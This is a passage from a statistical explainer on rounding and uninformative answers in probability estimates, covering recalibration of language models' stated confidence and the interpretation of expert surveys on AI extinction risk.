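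Both versions predicted survival well up to about age 84. At 90, the mean version implied a 55 percent chance of living another eight years and the mode version implied 45 percent, but about 20 percent of people that age did so. Allowing for uninformative answers removed less than a third of the error. The rest could be real optimism or other mistakes in the answers.

The mode version also estimated differences between people more accurately, though it still greatly understated them. In the data on actual deaths, people who exercised regularly had a 12.8-percentage-point higher chance of surviving from age 75 to 95, after adjustment for other characteristics. The mean version put the difference at 1.9 points and the mode version at 3.5. These results support modeling uninformative answers rather than taking them at face value, at least for unlikely events. They don't show that this model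 is best, because Hudomiet and Willis didn't test the interval reading or other models of round answers, which they say "might work equally well".

In a 2011 paper, Clements tested the interval reading on the economic forecasters' probabilities of a fall in output, which often disagreed with the same people's forecasts of growth. Allowing for rounding reduced the disagreement but left the overall findings much the same. Rounding therefore can't explain most of the inconsistency, but this result doesn't show whether the forecasters' true beliefs lay inside the intervals. The validation of redistribution described earlier compared it with answers on a numeric scale, not with outcomes.

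Comparing the methods directly would require more than one measure of success, because they produce different things. Researchers would test the interval reading by checking whether events happen at rates inside the intervals and how wide the intervals have to be. They would compare a mixture model's estimate of uninformative 50s with the value of f from outcomes, and the corrected average from redistribution with the share of events that happened. They couldn't rank the methods by Brier score alone, because an interval has no score until someone picks a number from it, and redistribution doesn't specify which individual forecasts to change.

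The tournament data contain enough forecasts per person to infer rounding types, but volunteers could presumably skip questions they knew nothing about, so fifty-fifty answers may have been rare. The Health and Retirement Study may be better for studying these answers, because researchers later learn who died, and in recent interviews, interviewers ask people who say 50 about their survival whether they mean equal chances or are just unsure. The oldest participants would be especially useful, because 16 percent of those over 84 said 50 in 2002, although their true chances of reaching the age in the question were low. If the "unsure" group in later interviews survives about as often as other people their age, while the "equal chances" group survives about half the time, that would be strong evidence for treating the two kinds of 50 differently.

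## Turning a model's stated confidence into a usable probability

Recalibration replaces each stated value with a probability estimated from past outcomes, as in the earlier example of reading GPT-5.2's 95 as 85. Language models use so few values that a developer can often do this one value at a time.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions like those it will face in use, and the developer counts the right and wrong answers at each distinct confidence value. In the table below, the 421 answers with a stated confidence of 95, their 85 percent accuracy, and the overall accuracy of 81 percent match what Dai and Wang found for GPT-5.2. The other counts are invented.

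| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right | 95% interval for the true rate | Beliefs that round to this value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 83.2–100% | 97.5–100% |
| 95 | 358 | 63 | 85.0% | 81.6–88.4% | 92.5–97.5% |
| 90 | 238 | 52 | 82.1% | 77.7–86.5% | 87.5–92.5% |
| 85 | 108 | 34 | 76.1% | 69.0–83.1% | 82.5–87.5% |
| 70 | 56 | 24 | 70.0% | 60.0–80.0% | 67.5–72.5% |
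| 50 | 30 | 17 | 63.8% | 50.1–77.6% | 47.5–52.5% |

Answers without a usable number, which can be common in small models, need their own row. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven open models on school science questions and on TruthfulQA. Ten of them almost always gave a usable confidence, but the smallest Llama model did so for only 72 percent of questions.

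### Testing whether rounding explains the gap

The next step is to check whether the model could simply have rounded well-calibrated beliefs. For the answers at 95, the sampling error is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 421) = 3.4 percentage points

either way, so the true rate is probably between 81.6 and 88.4 percent. If the model had rounded calibrated beliefs to the nearest five, the rate would be between 92.5 and 97.5 percent. The two ranges don't overlap, so rounding alone can't explain the gap.

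The result for 90 depends on how coarsely the model rounds. Rounding to the nearest five can't explain a rate of at most 86.5 percent, but rounding to the nearest ten could, because a stated 90 would then cover beliefs from 85 to 95. The model gave many answers of 85 and 95, though, so it probably doesn't round to tens. The ranges overlap at 85, 70 and 50, which means only that the developer has too few answers to rule out rounding.

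The formula fails when every answer is right, because it gives a sampling error of zero. The table therefore uses an exact calculation for the 20 answers with a stated confidence of 100. A model with a true accuracy of 83.2 percent would get all 20 right about 2.5 percent of the time, so the interval starts at 83.2 percent.

### Replacing the stated values

The developer can now replace 95 with 85. Replacing 100 with 100 would be rash, since it rests on only 20 answers. A simple remedy is to add some imaginary answers to each group, in proportions that match the model's overall accuracy. With eight right and two wrong,

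recalibrated value = (right + 8) / (answers + 10).

For the 20 answers with a stated confidence of 100, this gives 28/30, or 93 percent. The estimate for the large group at 95 changes only from 85.0 to 84.9 percent. Statisticians call the imaginary answers a "prior" and the pull toward the average "shrinkage".

The developer chooses how much weight to give the prior. A stated confidence of 100 percent becomes 96 percent if the prior counts as four right answers and one wrong, and 83 percent if it counts as 80 right and 20 wrong. The developer can try several weights and keep the one with the lowest Brier score on questions left out of the counts.

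Calculating accuracy separately for each stated confidence ignores the order of the values, so answers at 85 may by chance look more reliable than answers at 90. Isotonic regression fixes this by merging neighboring values until accuracy never falls as stated confidence rises. If 40 of 50 answers at 85 are right and 75 of 100 at 90 are right, it gives both values the combined rate of 115/150, or 77 percent. The result is a step function, which can give the same output across a range of stated values.

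An isotonic step can be exactly 0 if every answer in it was wrong, or exactly 1 if every answer was right. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026), every answer in a group of 25 questions received a probability of 0 or 1. A program that acts on confidence would treat those answers as certain. *Pinocchio* (2026) keeps isotonic outputs between 0.01 and 0.99, and Khan and Misri suggest 0.02 to 0.98. Such limits give a step with 20 right answers out of 20 the same probability as one with 200 out of 200, whereas shrinkage gives 93 percent for the first and 99 percent for the second.

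Platt scaling uses one smooth curve for all values. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which are 0 at 50 percent and 2.94 at 95 percent:

new log-odds = a × (old log-odds) + b.

With a = 0.4 and b = 0.57, the curve turns 95 into 85, 90 into 81, 85 into 78, 70 into 71 and 50 into 64. These values are close to the rates in the table. The log-odds of 100 percent are infinite, so the developer first has to replace 100 with something like 99.5, which the curve turns into 94.

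Temperature scaling, a popular and simpler version of Platt scaling, leaves out b. (It is unrelated to the temperature setting that makes a model's answers more random.) Without b, scaling can't move a value from above 50 to below 50, however often the model is wrong. One of Shen's models was right on 22 percent of TruthfulQA questions but stated high confidence throughout. After temperature scaling, its confidence was still off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 6 after Platt scaling.

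Small groups are the main weakness of methods based on counting. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) tested histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of the answers in its range, much like counting value by value. Binning reduced the error in three of four tests but increased it from 0.176 to 0.232 in the fourth, where Platt scaling reduced it to 0.026. Khan and Misri found that removing at least 35 percent of the error took 20 checked answers per group of questions with Platt scaling, 40 with histogram binning and 80 with isotonic regression. Their model, Laya, calculates its probabilities directly instead of stating them in text, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

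A reasonable compromise is to use the counts for the two or three values that make up most answers and a Platt curve for the rest. If the stated values are already accurate, it is better to leave them alone. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), isotonic regression reduced one model's error from 0.322 to 0.038 on one set of questions but raised it from 0.014 to 0.019 on another.

### Checking the result on fresh questions

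A recalibrated model looks well calibrated on the questions used to recalibrate it. Khan and Misri's isotonic regression had an error of zero on those questions and 0.108 on others, compared with 0.143 before recalibration. To test the correction on unseen questions despite having limited data, they used cross-fitting. They divided the questions into five parts, fitted the correction on four, applied it to the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been left out once.

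Even ordinary cross-fitting can give too optimistic a result when the questions resemble each other. When Khan and Misri used a separate temperature for each type of question, the error fell from 0.143 to 0.073 with that method. It fell only to 0.099 when they left out a whole test set at a time, which is more like using the model on new questions.

In the table, the stated values have a Brier score of 0.158, which is worse than the 0.154 from saying 81 percent every time. Recalibration improves the score to 0.150, though the gain would probably be a little smaller on new questions.

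### Calibration error when answers are tied

The errors quoted above are mostly versions of expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ranges of confidence, called bins:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

If each value in the table has its own bin, the error is

0.421 × 10.0 + 0.290 × 7.9 + 0.142 × 8.9 + 0.047 × 13.8 = 8.4 percentage points.

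Answers given at 100% or 70% confidence add nothing to the error because their accuracy matches their stated confidence. Putting all answers in a single bin gives an error of only 7.1 points, because the model's underconfidence at 50% cancels some of its overconfidence elsewhere.

Errors can also cancel across question types. Laya was overconfident by 22 points on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 5 points on questions with three to five. Its overall calibration error was 0.073, about half the average of the errors for each type. Applying one temperature to all questions raised the overall error to 0.173, because the two types needed opposite corrections.

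Bins that each hold the same number of answers cause a different problem. Ten equal bins for 1,000 answers hold 100 each, so the 421 answers at 95 have to be split among several bins. If the data file lists right answers before wrong ones, some bins will contain only right answers at 95 and others only wrong ones. If no bin contained both, the measured error for this group would be

(358 × 5 + 63 × 95) / 421 = 18.5 points

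instead of 10. Replacing 95 with 85 would remove the real error, but the measured error would rise to 25.5 points. A developer would conclude that a perfect correction had made things worse.

Software can miscalculate calibration error, as it did in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026), a study of programs that detect fake images. On one set of images, a constant forecast of 83.8 percent was almost perfectly calibrated, because 83.0 percent of the images were fake. Its calibration error was 0.008, but the software reported 0.268. An earlier version of the study therefore wrongly concluded that weak detectors stay badly calibrated even after recalibration on the right kind of images.

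The safest rule is to keep answers with the same stated confidence in the same bin, which for most language models means one bin per value. Biswas instead broke ties at random before sorting and found that the results agreed with grouping by value.

Even a perfectly calibrated model will also show some calibration error, because the observed rates vary by chance. In Khan and Misri's simulations for their data, such a model's error exceeded 0.195 one time in twenty in a group of 25 questions, and exceeded 0.052 equally often in a group of 681. An error of 0.15 could therefore be due to chance in the small group, but it is clear evidence of a problem in the large one.

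### How many thresholds are left

Developers often use confidence to decide which answers a program can accept and which a person should check. Recalibration gives limited help with this choice because answers with the same stated confidence still share a value afterward, so the developer must accept or reject them together. With the model in the example, the developer has only six options.

| Accept answers stated at | Share accepted | Wrong among those accepted |
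|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 0% |
| 95 or more | 44.1% | 14.3% |
| 90 or more | 73.1% | 15.7% |
| 85 or more | 87.3% | 17.1% |
| 70 or more | 95.3% | 18.2% |
| Any value | 100% | 19.0% |

A developer who can tolerate a 10 percent error rate has to send 98 percent of the answers to a person. No threshold lets a developer accept 60 percent of them.

In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) counted the available thresholds in 25 combinations of nine models and three sets of yes-or-no questions. They turned each confidence into a probability of "yes", so that a "no" with a confidence of 95 became 5 percent. These probabilities separated "yes" cases from "no" cases well, with an average score of 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But each combination had only 1 to 13 thresholds, with a median of six. In a typical combination, 58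 percent of answers shared the most common confidence level.

When Sun and colleagues asked models for three decimal places, the models separated the cases less well in all six combinations tested. Adding small random numbers to the stated values doesn't help either, because it breaks ties without using any information about which answers are right.

Isotonic regression can leave a developer with fewer thresholds to choose from, because it merges different confidence values. In Shen's tests it reduced an average of 20.2 distinct values to 5.3, while Platt scaling kept them all. Neither method can fix scores that barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3 12B answered 89 percent of the science questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.509, so a right answer was barely more likely than a wrong one to have the higher confidence. Recalibration could move its scores to about 89 percent,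 which would be accurate on average but wouldn't show which answers to check.

The observed error rate above a threshold is also an estimate. In the example, 63 of the 441 answers with a stated confidence of 95 or more are wrong, or 14 percent. The exact one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the true error rate is about 17 percent, or about 19 percent after allowing for the developer's choice among six thresholds. Shen used this kind of bound with 200 checked questions per test. Only 3 of 22 combinations of model and test had a threshold that kept the error below 20 percent with the required certainty, and none had a threshold that kept it below 10 percent.

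### Token probabilities and repeated queries

To get more thresholds, a developer needs more information from the model. Token probabilities require the least extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. In a yes-or-no task, a developer can compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token. Sun and colleagues could do this for only two of their nine models, because the providers of the others didn't reveal token probabilities. For those two, the method gave 24 to 91 distinct levels and separated the cases slightly better than stated confidence did.

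Most of these levels were crowded near the top, with 65 to 94 percent of answers above 0.99. Temperature scaling spread them out. For GPT-4o-mini, it raised the share of answers that a developer could accept with at most 5 percent errors from 0–5 percent to 63–75 percent. This gain came entirely from the study's use of 200 fixed, evenly spaced thresholds, which were too far apart to separate the crowded values. Temperature scaling would not help a developer who could set any threshold, such as 0.9987.

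Whether token probabilities are the best measure of a model's confidence depends on the task. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared ways of measuring confidence in 23 variants of open models. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, agreement among ten sampled answers came second, and stated percentages were worst. When the models wrote free-form answers, the average token probability did worse than the models' verbal expressions of confidence. A long answer's token probabilities partly measure how predictable its wording is.

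Reasoning before answering can also make token probabilities less well calibrated. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, had models forecast events from prediction platforms. For Llama 3.3 70B, the probability of the "Yes" token had a calibration error of 0.265, compared with 0.119 for the stated forecast. The model wrote out its reasoning first, which usually determined the answer before the "Yes" or "No" token and so pushed the token probability toward 0 or 1.

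Asking a model the same question ten times costs about ten times as much as asking once. The simplest measure of confidence is the share of answers that agree, but it also has few possible values. With four options and ten answers, the most common answer must appear between 3 and 10 times, so there are only eight levels. Sun and colleagues got far more levels by asking ten different sub-questions about each case and combining the confidences with weights learned from checked answers. The median number of levels rose from 6 to 228, and the largest group of tied answers shrank from 58 to 3 percent.

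Having more confidence levels didn't reliably separate the cases better. The sub-questions outperformed a single stated confidence in only 4 of 25 combinations, and ten rewordings of the original question did so in 9. Weak models gained most. On one task, the rewordings raised a small Llama model's score from 0.80 to 0.95, while on another the sub-questions lowered GPT-4.1-mini's from 0.98 to 0.77. For a model that is already right more than about 90 percent of the time, the extra queries are worthwhile only if the developer needs finer thresholds.

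Averaging repeated forecasts and recalibrating have different benefits. Dai and colleagues found that averaging ten forecasts from Qwen3-32B improved the Brier score from 0.158 to 0.143, while isotonic regression improved it slightly more, to 0.137, using only a single forecast. But averaging also raised the AUROC from 0.661 to 0.700, while recalibration left it practically unchanged. A developer who can run the extra queries could do both.

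### Forecasts of cancer trials

Recalibration helps most when a model's numbers are extreme. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models for the chance that each of 675 late-stage cancer drug trials had been completed rather than stopped early. About 75 percent of them had. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85 percent of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.185 it would have scored by giving every trial a 75 percent chance.

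Fezzi replaced forecasts of 0 percent with 0.5 percent and 100 percent with 99.5 percent, then recalibrated all the forecasts with Platt scaling. The curve fitted on each half of the trials corrected the other half. DeepSeek's score improved to 0.148. The other three models' forecasts needed less correction, and their scores improved by only 0.005 to 0.010.

A rough estimate of where the gain came from assumes that all of DeepSeek's answers were 0 or 100. Its average forecast of 67.3 percent would then mean that it answered 100 for 67.3 percent of trials and 0 for the rest. Given the Brier score and the completion rate, about 89 percent of the trials at 100 and 46 percent of the trials at 0 would have run to completion. Replacing 100 with 89 and 0 with 46 gives a Brier score of 0.145, close to the one Fezzi reports. Most of the improvement comes from the zeros, because a forecast of 0 rules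 out completion and nearly half of those trials were completed.

Fezzi ran the same prompt six times on 150 of the trials, and for 21 percent of them DeepSeek's answer jumped between 0 and 100. Averaging the six runs would have shown that these forecasts were uncertain, but it takes six times as many queries. For all four models, however, the typical trial's forecast varied by only about 2 points.

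Recalibration didn't help DeepSeek tell the two kinds of trial apart. Its AUROC was 0.767 before and 0.755 after. Both figures overstate how well it can predict outcomes, because the prompt included the number of patients enrolled, which for a stopped trial is the number enrolled by the time it stopped. The models could also identify many of the trials from their design and may have remembered what happened.

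### When recalibration is enough

A developer who only wants the chance that an answer is right doesn't need the three survey methods if they have plenty of checked answers from the same model, prompt and type of question. Redistribution would move surplus 95s to other values, but the checked answers already show how often a 95 is right. The interval reading would replace 95 with 92.5 to 97.5, which excludes the observed accuracy of 85 percent. A mixture model would estimate how many of the 95s come from habit, which this developer doesn't need to know.

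The survey methods are still relevant to questions about the model itself, such as whether it has a stable belief that it rounds. Recalibration can't answer those questions, because rounding, habit and sincere overconfidence can all lead to the same correction.

### When recalibration fails

A correction that works on one task can be wrong for another. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, the best temperature in Shen's tests was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A stated confidence of 95 would stay at 95 with the first temperature and become 58 with the second. Dai and colleagues fitted their corrections to questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket. On later questions from the same platforms, isotonic regression cut Qwen3-32B's calibration error from 0.111 to 0.040. On questions from a third platform, Kalshi, the same method raised the error from 0.097 to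 0.141.

Reusing a correction on new kinds of data can cause the largest errors where the model is least accurate. Biswas fitted a correction for a fake-image detector using images from familiar generators, then applied it unchanged to images from other generators. The average error was 0.033 where the detector worked well and 0.451 where it could barely tell real images from fake ones. About 100 labeled images from a new generator were enough to bring the typical error down to between 0.03 and 0.05.

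The cancer-trial forecasts carry the same risk. A correction fitted to the main set would probably leave DeepSeek's forecasts too extreme on 136 other trials, which the registry first listed as completed or terminated on or after December 1, 2025. With the enrollment figure withheld for both sets, DeepSeek's AUROC was only 0.574 on those trials, compared with 0.716 on the main set.

New versions of a model also need new counts. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that corrections for mathematical answers carried over unevenly between models. A correction fitted to one model could work on another, while the reverse failed. Developers may not know that the model has changed. When Fezzi requested Gemini 3.5 Flash by name, Google's service supplied version 3.6. A developer should record which version answered and keep checking a sample of new answers. A sample of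 100 answers with a stated confidence of 95 has a sampling error of about 7 points, so it will reveal a drop in accuracy from 85 to 65 percent but could easily miss a drop to 80.

Ordinary recalibration requires known outcomes. When there are none, *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model as a reference. Suppose the main model gives half of a set of events a 10 percent chance and the other half 70 percent, which averages 40 percent, while the reference model gives every event 50 percent. These forecasts imply different numbers of events, so they can't both be right. The smallest change to the main model's forecasts that removes the contradiction raises them to 20 and 80 percent. If the reference is calibrated, this lowers the expected Brier score by at least 0.01.

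In tests on three families of language models, this method cut calibration error by more than 40 percent on common benchmarks. It can guarantee an improvement only when the two models contradict each other in this way. If the reference had also averaged 40 percent, the developer would have had no reason to change anything. The developer also needs evidence that the reference is reliable, which usually comes from outcomes on similar questions.

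## Reading an expert survey on AI risk when no outcomes exist

A developer can check a model's stated 95 percent confidence against its record of right and wrong answers. Nobody can do this with a researcher's estimate of a 5 percent chance of human extinction, so an analyst has to judge each interpretation of that number by its assumptions and by what else the same people said. The survey by Grace and colleagues offers the most material for this. In October 2023, they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people took part, 15 percent of those with working addresses.

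Each respondent received one of three questions at random. All three were about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they named different causes or deadlines.

| Cause and deadline | Answers | Mean | Median | Distance between quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 29 points |
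| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 19.9 points |

The quartiles are the values that cut off the lowest and the highest quarter of the answers.

### How many researchers can have said 50

Grace and colleagues have published the anonymized answers, so an analyst can count the answers of 50 percent. Even without that count, the summary figures limit how many there could be. The quartiles for the first question are 19 points apart, and they are almost certainly 1 and 20 percent, because hardly anyone answers 19. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reused the same answers and found that the middle 90 percent ran from 0 to 70 percent. Together with the median, these figures imply the following limits.

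| Answer to the first question | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 5% to 25% |
| 1 or less | At least 25% |
| 5 or less | More than 50% |
| 10 or more | 41% to 50% |
| Exactly 50 | At most 20% |
| 70 or more | At least 5% |

At most 25 percent of respondents answered above 20, and at least 5 percent answered 70 or more, so at most 20 percent can have answered 50. In the invented group of 1,000 researchers from earlier examples, 24 percent said 50, a larger share than is possible in this survey.

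If a share s of the respondents said 50, everyone else averaged

(16.2 − 50 × s) / (1 − s).

| Share who said 50 | Mean of all other answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.2% |
| 5% | 14.4% |
| 10% | 12.4% |
| 15% | 10.2% |
| 20% | 7.8% |

The number of 50 percent answers is therefore the first thing to look up in the data. Until someone has counted them, 10 percent of all answers is a reasonable middle value for trying out the methods.

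### The three methods on the first question

If a tenth of the respondents answered 50 percent and all of those answers are surplus, spreading them in proportion to the other answers lowers the mean to 12.4 percent. If only half are surplus, the mean falls to 14.3 percent.

The median hardly changes when some high answers are removed. Removing a tenth of the answers, all from above the median, moves the median to the old 45th percentile. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics by the group that runs the survey, gives this figure in a passage about people who dropped out. With the three questions combined, the 45th percentile is 5 percent, the same as the median, because so many researchers answered 5. The median would drop to the old 40th percentile, which is somewhere from 1 to 5 percent, only if a fifth of the respondents had said 50 and their answers were removed.

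The median is much less precise under the interval reading. If everyone rounds to the nearest five, the median belief could be anywhere from 2.5 to 7.5 percent, a threefold range. That range is probably too wide, because people often round more finely near zero, and at least a quarter of these respondents gave an answer of 1 or less. On the question with the 100-year limit, the distance of 19.9 points between the quartiles suggests a lower quartile of 0.1 percent, which would mean that some researchers used decimals.

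If respondents rounded to the nearest 5 or more finely, rounding shifted the mean by at most 2.5 points in either direction. The lower limit can be tightened a little because someone who answered 1 can have rounded up by at most half a point, and someone who answered 0 can't have rounded up at all. A quarter of respondents gave one of these two answers, so the mean belief is between 14.2 and 18.7 percent.

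Accounting for participants who gave no number widens the bounds further. The three questions together have 2,637 answers, so about 5 percent of participants didn't answer. If the same share didn't answer the first question, letting their missing answers range from 0 to 100 would by itself put the mean between 15.4 and 20.5.

A mixture model would fit this survey poorly if it used Kleinjans and van Soest's bell curve, which runs over the probability itself and cuts off at 0 and 100. To give a median of 5 and an upper quartile of 20, the curve would need a standard deviation of about 22 points. That would put 41 percent of the beliefs at 0, although at most a quarter of the respondents said 0. A bell curve over the log-odds, the scale used earlier for Platt scaling, fits far better. The table compares the two curves with the survey, whose median and upper quartile both curves match by design.

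| | Curve over probability | Curve over log-odds | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0% | 1.1% | 1% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Upper quartile | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 95th percentile | 42% | 70% | 70% |
| Mean | 11.6% | 15.5% | 16.2% |

On the log-odds curve, about 3.1 percent of beliefs lie between 45 and 55 percent. Suppose again that a tenth of the respondents said 50, and that everyone with a real estimate rounds to the nearest ten in the middle of the scale. The share of all respondents who gave fifty-fifty answers is then

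(0.10 − 0.031) / (1 − 0.031) = 7.1 percent,

so 71 percent of the fifties are uninformative. If people instead round to the nearest 25 in the middle, 7.9 percent of beliefs become 50 anyway, and only 23 percent of the fifties are uninformative.

The curve fits well without any surplus of 50% answers, which is weak evidence against a large surplus. But quartiles and means are poor at detecting one. If everyone who believed 40% or 60% had answered 50%, none of the figures in the table would have changed much.

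Here are the results side by side. All rows except the first two assume that a tenth of the respondents said 50.

| Method | Assumption | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | Every number is exact | 16.2% | 5% |
| Interval | Everyone rounds to fives or finer | 14.2–18.7% | 2.5–7.5% |
| Interval | As above, but a 50 covers 25–75 | 11.9–21.0% | 2.5–7.5% |
| Interval | As above, but a 50 covers 0–100 | 9.4–23.5% | 0.5–7.5% |
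| Redistribution | Half of the fifties are surplus | 14.3% | Probably 5% |
| Redistribution | All of the fifties are surplus | 12.4% | Probably 5% |
| Mixture | Others round to 25s in the middle | 15.4% | Probably 5% |
| Mixture | Others round to tens in the middle | 13.6% | Probably 5% |

The single estimates range from 12 to 16 percent. They differ mainly because each is based on a different guess about how many people answered 50 without having an opinion, which can't be determined from the answers to this one question. They also all rely on the assumption that these people would otherwise have answered like their colleagues. The widest interval, 9 to 23 percent, is the only row that doesn't rely on this assumption.

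It also matters whether a threshold includes answers equal to it. Grace and colleagues write that between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave a "greater than 10%" chance, but the chart they refer to counts answers of 10 percent or higher. These groups differ because many respondents answered exactly 10 percent. A threshold of 9 or 11 percent would make clear whether those answers are counted.

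### Zeros and very small chances

A researcher who answers 0 may think extinction by AI is impossible, may put it at 0.4 percent and round down, or may mean something like one in a million. These differences hardly affect the mean. Even if a tenth of the respondents answered 0 and all of them meant 0.4 percent, correcting their answers would raise the mean by only 0.04 percentage points. AI Impacts makes the same point, and adds that many answers of 0 and 1 percent may well stand for tiny fractions of a percent.

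The difference between a 0.4 percent chance of extinction and a one-in-a-million chance matters a great deal for decisions. If extinction killed 8 billion people, the first would amount to 32 million expected deaths and the second to 8,000. A government might spend far more to remove the first risk than the second.

Some ways of combining estimates are also very sensitive to zeros. The geometric mean multiplies all n estimates and takes the nth root, so a single 0 makes the whole result 0. Analysts who use it have to replace each 0 with a small number of their choice. Choosing 0.1 percent instead of 0.0001 percent raises the result by 41 percent if a twentieth of the answers are zeros, and fourfold if a fifth are. A chart on a logarithmic scale requires the same kind of choice because it can't show 0. Kauk draws every value of 0.1 percent or less at the bottom edge.

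An answer of 5 percent may even reflect a belief in a tiny probability. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. A drop of that size would turn 5 percent into about 1 in 20 million.

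AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that this applies to its survey. Someone who thinks the chance is minuscule and feels they must enter a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10 percent or more, and it would be strange if they meant what they entered while those who entered 5 were confusedly trying to express a tiny number. And if a few examples could shrink people's estimates so much, researchers who have thought a lot about the subject should give much lower numbers than the others, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones.

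The first two arguments are good. The third is weaker because people who worry about AI have more reason to think about it, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. One of their figures also needs correcting, because they report that 71 percent of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue put more than 10 percent on an extremely bad outcome, but elsewhere they give a median of 5 percent for what seems to be the same group and question. On the extinction questions, the medians are 9 percent for people who had thought more and 5 percent for people who had thought less, a modest difference.

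The experiment is hard to interpret because the example of a lightning strike, at 1 in 300,000, may remind people how small a probability can be or may simply pull their answers toward small numbers. It does show that answers at the low end of the scale depend on how the question is asked. A survey could ask everyone who answers 0 or 1 a second question with finer choices, much as Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer did for swine flu.

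### Wording against rounding

Human inability to control AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second question describes a narrower event than the first, and its probability can't be higher. Yet the mean answer was 3.2 points higher and the median was twice as high. Respondents received their question at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. The difference in means is 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the 2022 survey showed a gap in the same direction (20.5 against 15.7 percent). Naming a concrete cause probably makes the event easier to imagine.

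Adding a 100-year limit lowered the mean by 1.8 points, as it should, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

In a question with a different structure, the respondents also assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100 percent among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 9 percent across the 2,704 answers for the worst outcome. "Extremely bad" sounds broader than extinction, so its mean ought to be at least 16.2 percent.

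Fifty-fifty answers alone probably don't explain this gap. They could contribute to it, because people who divide 100 percent among five outcomes have little reason to put 50 on one of them out of ignorance, and 20 for each would be a more natural way to say "no idea". But to explain the whole gap, almost 18 percent of respondents would have had to answer 50 on the extinction question without meaning it, which is close to the maximum that the survey's figures allow. The 2022 results are also hard to reconcile with this explanation, because the same two formats gave similar means that year, 14 and 15.7 percent, and a habit of saying 50 is unlikely to have appeared within fourteen months.

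| Source of the difference | Change in the mean on the first question |
|---|---|
| Rounding to fives, everyone in the same direction | 2.5 points at most |
| Naming loss of control as the cause | +3.2 points |
| Dropping fifties, if a tenth said 50 | −3.8 points |
| Dividing 100 percent among five outcomes | −7.2 points |

Ordinary rounding is the smallest of these even in the worst case, where everyone rounds the same way. Reporting more than one of the questions therefore matters more than identifying types of rounding.

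Wording affects dates even more. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do all tasks better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance for all occupations only by 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for two such similar events are about 70 years apart.

### Formats that hide or move the heaps

In March 2026 the physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked the audience at an event at Harvard the first extinction question. Soares gave a talk on why advanced AI threatens human survival, and Kestin raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who filled in the survey before and after the event.

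The audience chose one of seven ranges instead of writing a number. The median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range before the event and the 60 to 80 percent range afterward. Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate means of 50.5 percent before the event and 56.9 percent afterward.

Data collected in ranges can't show a cluster of answers at exactly 50 percent. A careful estimate of 43 percent, an exact 50 and a "no idea" all fall in the same range, and its label, "roughly a coin flip", invites people to choose it when they mean "no idea". The lowest range likewise hides differences between small chances, because it covers everything under 5 percent and is labelled "very unlikely or impossible".

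The analyst knows how much rounding the ranges can introduce, however, because none is wider than 20 points. The true means are therefore at most 10 points from the published ones, which puts them between 40.5 and 60.5 before the event and between 46.9 and 66.9 after it. These bounds overlap, but the evidence for a rise doesn't depend on them, because 29 of the 35 people who changed their answer moved up. The size of the rise is less certain, since a move from 59 to 61 counts as 20 points.

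The audience's much higher median is poor evidence that opinion has shifted since 2023. These people had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they answered a question that assumed AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded".

When a survey question fixes the probability and asks for a year, answers cluster at round years instead of round probabilities. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked 170 experts in 2012 and 2013 by which year they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of machines that can do most human jobs. Because the question already specifies 50 percent, nobody can use that number to mean "I don't know". Someone without an opinion has to choose a year, and round ones such as 2050 come to mind first.

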